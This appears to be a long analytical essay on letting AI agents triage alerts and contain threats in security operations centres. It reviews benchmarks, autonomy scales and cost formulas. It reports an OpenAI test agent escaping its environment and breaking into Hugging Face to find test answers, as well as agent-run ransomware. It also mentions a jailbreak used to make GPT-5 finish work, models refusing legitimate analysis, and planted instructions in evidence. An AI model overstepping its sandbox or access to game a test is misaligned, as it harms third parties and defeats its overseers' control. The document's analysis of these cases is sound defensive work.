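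A SOC choosing a product needs to know what share of real attacks it dismisses. A common measure, the share of dismissed alerts that were harmless, can be high even if the product dismisses every attack. The researchers report that 99.3% of the alerts AIDA dismissed were harmless, but if only 50 alerts in 10,000 are real attacks, a program that dismissed everything would score 99.5%.

### Tests with newer models

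Newer models have done much better in a test that gave them the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 135 alerts from two research datasets, 55 of them real. The agent received each alert with a recording of the surrounding network traffic and had to classify it as true or false.

| Model | Attack alerts dismissed (of 55) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 80) |
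|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

GPT-5 had no false positives on the 80 harmless alerts, but with so small a sample, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.7%, or about 370 false alarms a day in the example above. The test also differs from ALERT-BENCH in two ways, since it used newer models and didn't require them to find the evidence, so we can't tell how much each difference affected the results.

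The other part of the study used 25 larger incidents, each with a series of questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, answering 82% of the questions on average, but it got every question right in only eight incidents. Early failures often caused later ones. For example, an agent that couldn't extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic couldn't answer the questions about what the PDF did.

*AuditBench*, from June 2026, found the opposite problem to ALERT-BENCH. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues gave five leading models a targeted stretch of system logs in each of 51 scenarios. Several models recognised data theft well, but on the other tasks they frequently reported harmless activity as an attack. Unusual file names and large volumes of activity seemed to trigger these false alarms. Models may be too suspicious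 when given strange-looking logs and too relaxed when their own searches find nothing. If so, a SOC can't assume that an agent that over-reports in one test will be equally cautious in the SOC's own SIEM.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) tested the newest models on 31 questions from a public training exercise by Splunk, a SIEM maker. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, and two versions of GPT-5.6 earned more than 91%. But the questions were about attacks known to have happened, so no model had to decide whether an alert was real. The exercise dates from 2017, and some models could answer many of the questions without the logs, which suggests that they had seen the answers in training. As in ALERT-BENCH, spending more didn't help much. Doubling the budget for DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%.

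Some models also refused to do the work. Claude Fable 5 refused at some point in 5 of 93 runs in that test, and Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules) to make GPT-5 finish their scenarios. A SOC should send any alert the agent refuses to investigate to an analyst.

Searching for attacks without an alert to start from is harder still. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a test of 11 leading models by Simbian, which sells AI security agents. All 11 failed. A model failed if it found half or less of the malicious activity for any one attack tactic.

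### Checking the alerts that the agent closed

A SOC could have people review every verdict, including decisions to close an alert. Vectra AI's *Agentic SOC explained*, a vendor's page, cites a 2026 survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners in which 57% of the teams using AI did this. Reviewing every verdict is hardly realistic with 10,000 alerts a day, and reviewers who rushed would probably miss a lot.

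Checking a random sample takes less time, but missed attacks are so rare among closed alerts that the sample has to be large. If a share *p* of the closed alerts are really attacks, a sample of *n* has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ of including at least one. For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*p*. With roughly 9,840 closures a day, the numbers look like this:

| Real alerts dismissed per day | Share of closures | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one | Time at 10 minutes each |
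|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (about Direct-Prompt's rate) | 0.20% | 1,500 | 250 hours |
| 5 | 0.05% | 5,900 | 980 hours |
| 1.6 (AIDA's rate) | 0.016% | 19,000 | 3,200 hours |

A SOC that checked 100 closures a day would need about two weeks to have a good chance of discovering that its agent was as bad as Direct-Prompt. It would need about six months for an agent as good as AIDA. Both would take somewhat longer in practice, because the checkers will fail to recognise some attacks.

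Finding no attacks among the closed alerts a team checks is weak evidence that the agents dismiss none. If a team checks 3,000 closed alerts in a month and all are harmless, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 0.1% of closed alerts are attacks. That could still mean nearly ten wrongly closed alerts a day.

The team could roughly double the number of mistakes it finds per hour by starting with the closures where no search returned a record. In ALERT-BENCH, about 18% of those were attacks, compared with 9% of the other closures. But about two thirds of the missed attacks were among the other closures, so the team would have to sample those as well.

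Another option is to run several agents and escalate an alert if any of them classifies it as a real attack. Together, the five simpler approaches caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, whereas the best single approach caught 134. But together they also escalated 143 of the harmless alerts. At that rate, the SOC in the example would get about 1,400 false alarms a day, which is far more than AIDA would produce while also catching fewer attacks.

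The team can measure the false-negative rate with much less work by planting test attacks. It simulates an attack, lets the resulting alerts go to the agent as usual, and sees which ones the agent closes. Because the team knows that every planted alert is an attack, it doesn't have to search through thousands of harmless ones. If the agent escalates 59 out of 59 independent test alerts, the team can be 95% confident that it dismisses fewer than about 5% of attacks like those. But the tests have to resemble the attacks the team is worried about, because an agent that escalates 59 web scans could still dismiss the login with the clerk's stolen password.

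## A five-level scale of autonomy and the formula behind it

Testing an agent with planted attacks gives a SOC some idea of how often the agent is wrong, but the SOC still has to decide which actions the agent may take on its own. Mohsin and colleagues offer a scale for this decision, from Level 0, where people do everything, to Level 4, where they mostly audit. Their formula combines a task's difficulty, its risk and the analysts' trust in the AI into an autonomy score, normally between 0 and 1.

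### Five levels modelled on driving

| Level | Score | Example | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Manual | About 0 | Analysts read raw logs and block addresses by hand | Everything |
| 1: AI-assisted | 0.2–0.4 | A SIEM scores alerts by severity and suggests resetting a password | Decides, then acts |
| 2: Semi-autonomous | 0.4–0.6 | A SOAR platform prepares to isolate a critical server and waits | Approves or rejects |
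| 3: Conditionally autonomous | 0.7–0.8 | An agent deletes phishing emails and isolates infected machines | Supervises and handles unusual cases |
| 4: Fully autonomous | 0.9–1.0 | An agent contains a ransomware attack, starts the recovery and writes the report | Audits from time to time |

In the full version of the Level 2 example, the platform starts isolating machines as soon as it detects malware, and asks an analyst only about critical servers and privileged accounts. The same platform, at the same level, would therefore treat the clerk's laptop and the payroll server differently.

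Mohsin and colleagues took the idea from the car industry's standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which has six levels. PAVE's handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts the main division between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person is driving and must constantly supervise the software, even with their feet off the pedals. From Level 3, the person isn't driving, but the chart in *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, shows that at Level 3 they must still take over when the car alerts them to do so.

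The SOC levels don't match the driving levels with the same numbers. At Level 2, a car's software steers and brakes while the driver watches (human on the loop), whereas a SOC's software waits for permission to act (human in the loop). No driving level requires the driver to approve each turn before the car makes it. Level 1 doesn't match either, because the AI in a SOC only gives advice at that level, and SAE International excludes systems that only warn or inform the driver from Level 1.

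According to ANSI, the US standards body, the 2021 edition of the driving standard advises describing the driving as automated, rather than the vehicle. This would be worth copying for security agents. It is clearer to say that an agent isolates laptops at Level 3 than to call it a Level 3 agent, which would let a vendor advertise a high level as a mark of quality. Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, argue that something like this happened with cars, where a scale meant to give engineers clarity now helps developers far more than the public.

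### The three formulas

The autonomy score is

A = 1 − (λ₁·C + λ₂·R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk, and T is the analysts' trust in the AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂, also between 0 and 1, set how much complexity and risk count. The first bracket is a penalty for hard or risky tasks, which higher trust reduces, so that at a trust of 0.8 a fifth of the penalty remains.

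Human involvement, H, is whatever autonomy leaves over:

H = 1 − A

Trust has a formula of its own:

T = α₁·E + α₂·P + α₃·(1 − U)

E is explainability (how well the AI can justify its output), P is the AI's performance history and U is its uncertainty. The three α weights add up to 1.

Mohsin and colleagues don't work through any numbers, so the inputs below are invented. Both λ weights are 0.5.

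| Action | C | R | T | Calculation | A | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a known bad address | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1 − 0.15 × 0.1 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| Isolate a key server, high trust | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 − 0.75 × 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Isolate a key server, low trust | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 − 0.75 × 0.7 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

Blocking the address comes out at Level 4, which seems right. Isolating the server comes out at Level 2 when trust is low, so an analyst would have to approve it. When trust is high, the score falls in the gap between Levels 3 and 4. Neither level requires approval, so the agent could take payroll offline by itself.

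### Enough trust outweighs any risk

When T is 1, the second bracket is zero and A is 1 for every action, however dangerous. The problem starts well below perfect trust. If the λ weights add up to 1, the penalty can't be more than 1, so A can't be lower than T. An agent with a trust of 0.9 therefore gets Level 4 for even the riskiest and most complex actions. In the server example, A passes the top of the Level 2 range once trust rises above about 0.47.

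Multiplying risk by (1 − T) would make sense if T were the probability that the AI is right, because R(1 − T) would then be the expected harm from its mistakes. But under that reading, the Level 4 threshold would let the AI take the worst action on the scale with a one-in-ten chance of disaster and nobody checking first.

Mohsin and colleagues define T as the analyst's confidence in the AI, not the probability that the AI is right, and an analyst can be confident for bad reasons. In ALERT-BENCH, all but one of the alerts that the simplest agent escalated were real. An analyst who saw only those alerts would think the agent was excellent, because they would never see the attack alerts it dismissed.

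The trust formula includes performance, but a good explanation can make up for a bad record. Suppose the three α weights are equal. An agent with E = 0.9, P = 0.9 and U = 0.4 has a trust of 0.8. So does an agent that explains itself fluently (E = 1) and never expresses doubt (U = 0) but has a poor record (P = 0.4). The formula gives both the same autonomy, although I would not want the second agent acting on the payroll server.

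Mohsin and colleagues use T in a second sense. In a table of example tasks, T is the trust that safe delegation requires, and they rate it "low" for investigating a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet). Taken literally, this means one of the hardest tasks requires the least trust. They probably mean that analysts have little trust in AI for such work, which is different from how much trust the work requires.

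Some of the other faults are easier to fix. The α weights must add up to 1, but the λ weights have no such limit. If both λ weights are 1, isolating the server at low trust gives A = 1 − 1.5 × 0.7 = −0.05 and human involvement of 105%. The level ranges also leave out scores between 0 and 0.2, between 0.6 and 0.7, and between 0.8 and 0.9, and 0.4 belongs to two levels.

The equation H = 1 − A is harder to fix, because under it more autonomy always means less human control. Suppose one agent isolates the clerk's laptop at once and alerts an analyst, who can reconnect it within minutes. Another agent waits for an analyst who approves every request without reading it. H is higher in the second case, but the analyst in the first has more real control. If a SOC adds a stop button and lowers R to reflect it, A rises and H falls, even though the button adds human control.

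### What Mohsin and colleagues could reply

The formula could be defended as only an illustration of how the three quantities relate, with each SOC choosing its own weights and thresholds. The paper does say that trust needs continuous monitoring, and that an AI should start with little autonomy and gain more as it proves reliable. The paper could also cap the λ weights, close the gaps and treat H as a definition.

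Their best reply is that people should keep control of critical decisions, such as taking down a service, whatever the score. That would protect the payroll server. But this rule is in their text, not in the formula, and a SOC that follows it would know to ask about the server without calculating A. For less critical actions, the score depends on C and R, but the paper gives no method for measuring either, so two SOCs could reasonably give the same action a risk of 0.4 and 0.8.

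### The port exercise

Mohsin and colleagues tried out the framework in a cyber range, a simulated network where one team attacks and another defends. The range copied a port's systems. The attackers tried to falsify water-depth readings, sabotage a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and disrupt the port's driverless trains.

The defenders had an AI assistant called CyberAlly. *CyberAlly* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier demonstration of it. The assistant posts a summary of each suspicious alert in the team's chat, with recommended commands and reasons, and the defenders decide whether to open a ticket. In the port exercise, it started at Level 1, moved to Level 2, and reached Level 3 for some low-risk tasks as analysts came to trust it.

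| Measure | Without CyberAlly | With CyberAlly |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 70% | 35% |
| Time to investigate | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Mean time to respond | 8 hours | 90 minutes |
| Tickets created automatically | 10% | 75% |

These are large improvements, but Mohsin and colleagues don't describe a comparison group, and the defenders may also have got better with practice. The exercise shows that a team can work with an assistant at several levels of autonomy. It doesn't test whether the formula gives the right level, because they don't report values of C, R, T or A for any action. They say that misclassifications were rare and that analysts reversed some unintended blocks, but they don't give a count of either or report how often analysts approved a bad proposal.

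The train scenario is the most worrying part. Once analysts trusted CyberAlly, it could take more actions while they supervised, and it isolated some of the controllers that regulate the trains' speed and unloading. Mohsin and colleagues present this as a success. The formula would also predict it, because greater trust allows more autonomy, in this case over some of the riskiest equipment in the port.

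In the version of CyberAlly that Kim and colleagues describe, a filter discards any alert it classifies as benign, without human approval, before the language model or the defenders consider it. The filter's precision and recall were both above 0.93 in their tests, but they did not score any other part of the system.

The best evidence on errors in the proposals themselves comes from a later assistant that an overlapping team tested on data from the same range. In *DEFENGRAPH*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2026) gave it 24 held-out cases. Using GPT-4o, it suggested 171 actions. Fifty matched actions the defenders had recorded, and six were faulty, meaning they would have disrupted harmless services. One would have cut a machine off the network because a registry entry had changed, and another would have blocked remote access after a harmless connection error. Most of the remaining 115 may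 have been reasonable steps that nobody wrote down.

Without background knowledge, the same model made five faulty suggestions out of 172, and ten matches. Better information produced five times as many matches but no fewer harmful mistakes, although the numbers are small. A SOC that measured performance by matches would raise P, and therefore the agent's autonomy, even though the risk of a harmful action hadn't changed. Wang and colleagues say human defenders would easily catch the faulty suggestions, but they don't report testing this.

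### Setting a level for each kind of action

The Security Autonomy Matrix, which Lenny Zeltser published in 2026, also has five levels adapted from driving. A person approves each action at Level 2, and the AI acts within set limits at Level 3. The main difference is that there is no overall score. For each workflow, the SOC sets separate levels for five kinds of action:

- **Read:** look up data, such as logs or mailboxes.
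- **Write:** change something that the AI can change back in the same system, such as isolating a laptop.
- **Send:** communicate with anyone outside the team.
- **Spend:** commit money or other resources.
- **Delete:** remove something that the team could recover only from a saved copy or by rebuilding it.

The SOC decides when a person must approve an action by asking how much damage a mistake could do and whether someone could undo it faster than the damage spreads. It also sets an expiry date for the AI's permissions and names a person who answers for the AI's actions. After that date, any permission above Level 2 drops to Level 2 until that person renews it.

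Trust still matters, but it is based on the agent's track record with one kind of action, and it has limits. In one sample entry, an agent that isolates machines accurately for a quarter can move from Level 2 to Level 3, but only for high-confidence detections and no more than five workstations per incident. Isolating servers still requires approval from the head of incident response. Two false isolations in a quarter would return the agent to Level 2.

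The table applies both methods to the clerk's case. The values of C and R are again invented, and both λ weights are 0.5. The last column is one reasonable reading of the matrix's rules.

| Action | C, R | A at T = 0.3 | A at T = 0.8 | Under the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up more evidence | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.96 | Read: Level 4, for the data the task needs |
| Isolate the laptop | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.79 | 0.94 | Write: Level 2, then Level 3 after a good record |
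| Close the alert | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.88 | Write: Level 2, because a thief could copy the data before anyone reopens it |
| Isolate the payroll server | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.85 | Write: Level 2 |
| Notify an authority | 0.5, 0.8 | 0.545 | 0.87 | Send: Level 1 or 2, because nobody can unsend it |

At low trust, the two methods agree except on the laptop, which a barely trusted agent could isolate at Level 3 under the formula. At high trust, every score is at least 0.85, so the formula no longer requires approval for anything. Under the matrix, a good record with laptops wouldn't entitle the agent to isolate the server or write to a regulator.

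They also disagree about difficult investigations. Mohsin and colleagues assign an autonomy of 0.1 to 0.3 to investigating a zero-day exploit, and 0.8 to 1.0 to blocking a known bad address. Under the matrix, most of the investigation counts as reading, so the agent could search freely and a person would approve any action it then proposed. This seems better for the clerk's case, where the agent should search as widely as it can before anyone decides what to do about her laptop. Complexity makes a wrong conclusion more likely, so the conclusion should be checked before anyone acts on it, but the agent can still search freely.

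The matrix's example entries are invented, and it comes with no trial showing that teams who use it make fewer mistakes. It also puts isolating the laptop and isolating the payroll server in the same category, Write, so someone has to judge how much damage each could do. Closing alerts would also need two entries, with Level 2 only for systems like the payroll server. For routine closures, the SOC could follow the example entry for reports from outside security researchers, where the AI closes exact duplicates itself and a person checks a sample every week.

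## When waiting for approval costs more than a wrong action

The formula and the matrix both limit the damage an AI can do by acting wrongly, but neither accounts for the damage an attacker does while the AI waits for permission. That damage depends on how fast attackers move and how long people take to answer.

### How fast attackers move

The usual measure of an attacker's speed is breakout time, the period between their first access and their move to a second system. CrowdStrike (2026), a security vendor, puts the average for criminal attacks in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. It calls the average a 65% increase in speed, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. *Breakout time shrinks* describes another case, in which the attacker began copying data out four minutes after getting in.

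These figures come from intrusions that CrowdStrike's own analysts tracked, and short breakout times help the company sell its products. They also leave out attackers who never reached a second system, because those attacks have no breakout time. Breakout time is measured from first access, which may be well before the first alert. In the clerk's case, the thief gets from her laptop to the payroll server in 20 minutes. A SOC that waits for both alerts acts after the thief has reached the server, and can only try to protect the data there.

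AI agents may make attacks faster still. On 1 July 2026, the security vendor Sysdig published its analysis of a ransomware attack it named JadePuffer. Sysdig believes this is the first publicly documented ransomware operation in which a language model agent did the work from reconnaissance to encryption (Cloud Security Alliance, *JadePuffer*, 2026). Security practitioners Badlani and Bansal report in *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* (2026) that the agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of attack code. When one login failed, it found a working alternative in 31 seconds. A SOC that blocks one route and then waits for permission to block the next could easily fall behind.

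People disagree about how independent the agent was. CyberScoop reports that it didn't carry out every step. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, a post for the vendor Expel, Scholes (2026) says that a person still directed the model. Scholes adds that this person seems to have been unskilled, because they stored no decryption keys and gave no payment address. This doesn't help victims, who can't recover their data without the keys even if they pay a ransom.

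### What happened at Hugging Face

JadePuffer is evidence of how fast an attacker moves. The best recent case for how fast a defender moves is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the company's own reconstruction. On Saturday 11 July, the agent gained full control of one machine at 19:53 UTC and administrator rights over several clusters of machines at 22:43. Its last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off its network access. It therefore had those rights for up to 39 and a half hours. (TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* dates the containment to 16 July, but that is when Hugging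 Face announced the intrusion.)

Hugging Face uses language models to triage its security data, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits them with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. But the system failed to raise the alert's severity, and according to TechTrenches it never alerted the on-call team. *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*, by the vendor Kaspersky, adds that automatic defences had blocked many of the agent's attempts over several days, but nobody followed them up. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

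None of these accounts attributes the delay to an approval step. Letting the software act without approval would probably have made very little difference, because software that rated the alert too low to wake anyone would have been unlikely to isolate a cluster in response.

OpenAI took longer to notice the attack on its own network. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) bases its dates on OpenAI's conference presentation. OpenAI's agents were attacking its infrastructure from 8 July, and the company identified the attack on 19 July. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some stolen credentials, Hugging Face had already revoked them.

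AI was more useful once people were responding. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. The first models it tried refused much of the work, so the team ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis also mattered for containment, because a defender can't deliberately revoke a stolen password without knowing that it was stolen. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered after decoding the agent's traffic.

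The damage was small for such a long intrusion. The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets related to the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service as a dry run, which simulates an action without performing it. An attacker with JadePuffer's aims could have destroyed a great deal in the same 39 hours. The harm from a delay therefore depends on what the attacker wants as well as how long the delay lasts.

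### How long people take

Good measurements of human response times are scarce. A well-known target, the 1-10-60 rule, allows one minute to detect an attack, ten to investigate it and 60 to deal with it. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* calls the rule obsolete because 60 minutes is about twice the average breakout time. Actual response times vary widely.

| Case | Time | What the time covers |
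|---|---|---|
| One high-severity alert, in *SherAgent* | 10–20 minutes | Investigation only |
| One incident described by van Rossum | 51 minutes | Containment, with a person approving each consequential step |
| The port exercise, with an AI assistant | 90 minutes | Average response |
| The port exercise, without the assistant | 8 hours | Average response |
| Hugging Face | Up to 39.5 hours | From the agent's gaining administrator rights over several clusters to its last action |
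| Capita | 58 hours | Quarantining one device |

The second row comes from van Rossum, a freelance technology executive who used an AI coding agent to respond to an incident and had to approve every consequential action himself. This is a single, self-reported case, but it shows that approval needn't take hours if someone is already at the keyboard.

All the times in the table except the first are longer than the average breakout time. However, waiting for approval is only part of a response. Badlani and Bansal use "decision latency" for the whole time between an alert and an authorised action, which includes gathering context, judging severity and escalating the case. Letting the AI act by itself removes only the wait for approval. If approval takes five minutes of an eight-hour response, the SOC should first find out what takes up the other seven hours and 55 minutes.

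### The expected cost of acting and of asking

Suppose an agent has proposed a containment action and the SOC must decide whether to let it act at once. The decision depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the attack is real.
- *F* is the cost of the action if it is wrong, such as a day without payroll.
- *L* is the extra loss that a real attacker causes while the proposal waits for approval.
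- *c* is the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects.

If the agent acts at once, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the mistake costs *F*:

Cost of acting at once = (1 − *p*)*F*

If the agent asks first, the reviewer rejects a share *c* of the wrong proposals. The other 1 − *c* go ahead and still cost *F*. When the attack is real, the wait costs *L*:

Cost of asking = (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*F* + *pL*

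Some costs are the same either way, so the comparison can ignore them. They include the damage the attacker did before the proposal and the disruption from containing a real attack. Subtracting (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*F* from both expressions shows that acting at once is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*cF* < *pL*

The left side is the average saving from the mistakes the reviewer catches, and the right side is the average loss from waiting. *L* is much smaller than the total damage from the attack because it covers only the damage the attacker adds between the proposal and the reviewer's answer.

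The figures below are invented, in dollars, with *p* at 0.7 throughout.

| Action | *F* | *L* | *c* | (1 − *p*)*cF* | *pL* | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the clerk's laptop | 300 | 5,000 | 0.6 | 54 | 3,500 | Act at once |
| Isolate the payroll server | 400,000 | 20,000 | 0.6 | 72,000 | 14,000 | Ask |
| Isolate the payroll server, with a weak reviewer | 400,000 | 20,000 | 0.1 | 12,000 | 14,000 | Act at once |

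For the laptop, even a perfect reviewer would save only $90 per proposal, while waiting for approval would lose $3,500. For the server, asking for approval is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than about 12% of the wrong proposals. A SOC therefore needs to know its reviewers' catch rate before it relies on approval for expensive actions. The experiments on human reviewers give some idea of what that rate might be.

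In the last row, acting at once has an expected cost of $120,000 in needless payroll outages, and asking first costs $122,000. Approval is no longer worth the delay because the reviewer catches almost no errors, but automatic isolation is just as dangerous as before. The SOC should improve the review or find a less drastic action, such as blocking only the laptop's connection to the server.

### Reviewers' time and wrong refusals

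The rule so far treats the reviewer's time as free and assumes that reviewers approve every correct proposal. Let *r* be the cost of one review, *w* the share of correct proposals that reviewers reject, and *M* the further loss when they do. Asking now costs an extra *r* + *pwM*, so acting at once is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*cF* < *pL* + *pwM* + *r*

For the server with the better reviewer, suppose that a review costs $20 and that rejecting a correct proposal costs another $500,000. At a refusal rate of 5%, the right side is $31,520, so asking is still cheaper. Asking stops being cheaper when reviewers reject more than about 17% of correct proposals. That rate is conceivable, since analysts dismiss 10–15% of real attacks in the human baseline in *SIR-Bench*. But reviewing a proposal is a different task from triaging an alert, so the refusal rate could be higher or lower.

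The cost of a review hardly affects the decision about the server, but it is the main argument against requiring human approval for every alert the AI closes. Badlani and Bansal would let the machine triage alerts because triage is reversible, but reopening an alert doesn't recover stolen data, so *F* can be large for closures too.

### Estimating the costs

*F* depends on how easily a particular organisation can undo the action. Badlani and Bansal give the example of wrongly revoking a credential, which is a trivial mistake if the organisation reissues credentials automatically but close to irreversible if the user has to file a support ticket and wait two business days. Two SOCs could therefore reasonably set different rules for the same action, and either might need to change its rule when its systems change.

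*L* depends on how long the answer takes. Suppose the thief causes $1,000 of damage a minute at the payroll server, so the $20,000 in the example represents a 20-minute wait. With a catch rate of 0.6, asking is cheaper if the answer comes within about 103 minutes. If nobody answers for four hours on a Saturday night, *L* reaches $240,000, and acting at once would have been much cheaper. A weekend outage may also do less harm to payroll, which lowers *F*. The SOC could reasonably require approval for the server on weekdays and allow automatic isolation at night, or pay somebody to be on call.

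Losses rarely grow this steadily. If the thief copies the whole database in the first four minutes, another hour's delay may add little to the loss. In a fast attack, much of the damage happens in the first few minutes, and sometimes even software will act too late to prevent most of it.

### Where the rule can mislead

*p* is hard to estimate precisely, because an agent's confidence score may be unreliable and the share of alerts that are real varies from one SOC to another. But the better choice is often the same over a wide range of *p*. With a catch rate of 0.6, acting at once is better for the laptop whenever *p* is above about 3.5%, but for the server only when it is above about 92%. The SOC needs a precise estimate only when the evidence puts *p* close to one of those thresholds.

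A team can estimate *p* from its own records. Badlani and Bansal recommend starting an agent in shadow mode, where it recommends actions but doesn't take them, and comparing its recommendations with the team's decisions. The agent can then earn permission to act on one type of alert at a time. The comparison works only if the team's decisions are reliable, and it won't reveal attacks that both the team and the agent miss.

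*p* must also be the probability that this particular action is right, because a model can detect a real attack and still act against the wrong target. OpenSec, a February 2026 study described by TechTrenches, tested four models as incident responders on evidence containing planted instructions. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every episode, with a false-positive rate of 82.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most restrained, acting in 62.5% of episodes with a false-positive rate of 45%. Every model correctly identified the real threat when it acted, but the models also acted against harmless targets. Newer models may show more restraint, but a SOC would have to test that before letting one isolate its servers.

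Software can also make the same mistake on many machines at once. Suppose a routine update makes 500 laptops look infected. Even if the rule allows the agent to isolate one laptop without approval, there is a stronger case for asking before it isolates all 500, because the two sides of the rule may not both grow 500-fold. Losing 500 laptops could stop the whole company working, which would do far more than 500 times the harm of losing one. If one attacker is behind all the alerts, the loss from waiting is probably less than 500 times *L*. A reviewer who sees 500 identical requests also has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong.

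A cap on automatic actions would help, like the limit of five workstations per incident in Zeltser's sample entry. But a real attack can spread to more machines than the cap covers, as when the Hugging Face intruder had a foothold on eleven. When an agent reaches its cap, it should keep the first five machines isolated and page someone about the rest.

Finally, attackers can provoke false alarms. If software locks any account that receives a burst of suspicious login attempts, an attacker who knows the payroll team's usernames can lock them all out on payday without knowing any of their passwords. Past records are a poor guide to *p* here, because the attacker chooses which alerts the SOC sees. The SOC could block the source of the attempts instead of the accounts, and exempt the accounts it would need in an emergency from automatic locks.

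### Containment that lapses unless someone confirms it

As a middle option between acting fully and waiting, the SOC can let the software contain the threat for a short time and page an analyst, who either confirms the action or lifts it. If nobody confirms it, the containment lapses. Kaspersky similarly recommends letting software temporarily block a user or machine that suddenly produces a large number of errors, or slow its traffic. Some security products already contain threats without prior approval, though not all of them set a time limit.

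Let *f* be the cost of a short containment that turns out to be wrong. If the analyst catches the mistake, the organisation pays *f* instead of *F*. If the short containment also stops a real attacker while the analyst decides, the wait no longer costs *L*:

Cost of temporary containment = (1 − *p*)[*cf* + (1 − *c*)*F*]

This is cheaper than acting at once whenever *f* is smaller than *F* and the reviewer catches anything at all. It is cheaper than asking first when (1 − *p*)*cf* < *pL*, which is the earlier rule with the short outage in place of the full one. Suppose that isolating the payroll server for half an hour costs $8,000 (another invented figure):

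| Option for the server | Expected cost, *c* = 0.6 | Expected cost, *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Ask first | $62,000 | $122,000 |
| Isolate for half an hour and ask | $49,440 | $108,240 |

Temporary containment is the best option in both columns, but it doesn't make up for a weak reviewer. In the second column, nearly all of the cost comes from wrong isolations that the reviewer confirms.

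The calculation also assumes that somebody answers within half an hour. If nobody answers one time in five, and a real attacker who gets back in causes another $500,000 of damage, the cost in the first column rises to about $110,000, nearly as much as acting at once. At Hugging Face, the alert didn't reach the people on call, so a half-hour block that needed their confirmation would have lapsed with the intruder still there.

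What happens when time runs out should therefore depend on the action. A laptop can reasonably stay isolated until someone looks at it, because isolating it by mistake does little harm. A payroll server may have to go back online, but the request should go to a second person first. The software also shouldn't keep renewing its own block, or a short outage could become a long one that nobody approved. An attacker might trigger the same half-hour outage repeatedly, so after the second or third time the SOC should have a person decide before the software acts again.

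Short blocks can fail even when people respond, because an attacker may wait for the block to lapse or use another route. On 4 July, OpenAI revoked the credentials its agents had compromised and patched the flaw they had used, but four days later the agents had found a new way to communicate, according to Willison.

In the clerk's case, the software could act at 14:25 by blocking only her laptop's connection to the payroll server and locking her account, because the thief has her password. Both measures would last half an hour. Payroll keeps running, and the analyst has until 14:55 to phone the clerk's manager. If the manager says that the clerk is travelling and covering for a colleague, the analyst lifts both measures, and the clerk has lost a few minutes' work. If the manager knows nothing about it, the analyst confirms both measures and looks for where else the thief has been.

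## Security products that contain threats without asking first

Software that blocks first and lets an analyst reverse the block later is already on sale. Microsoft Defender, a family of products that protect devices, accounts and email, automatically disables accounts and cuts off machines when it detects an attack with high confidence. The British company Darktrace sells software that learns how each device on a network normally behaves and blocks unusual activity, with or without an analyst's approval. Microsoft and Darktrace both publish success stories, but independent tests of how often their products act wrongly are hard to find.

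### Defender's automation levels

Defender has two separate systems that can act on their own, and the settings for one only partly control the other. The first investigates a device after an alert and cleans up malicious files. An administrator sorts the organisation's devices into groups and gives each group one of five automation levels. The table is based on the 2024 version of Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*.

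| Level | What Defender cleans up alone | What waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All files it judges malicious | Nothing |
| Semi, non-temporary folders | Files in temporary folders | Files anywhere else |
| Semi, core folders | Files outside the operating system's folders | Files in the operating system's folders |
| Semi, all folders | Nothing | All files |
| No automated response | Nothing | Nothing, because no automated investigation runs |

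Microsoft recommends full automation for everyone and has made it the default for new customers since August 2020.

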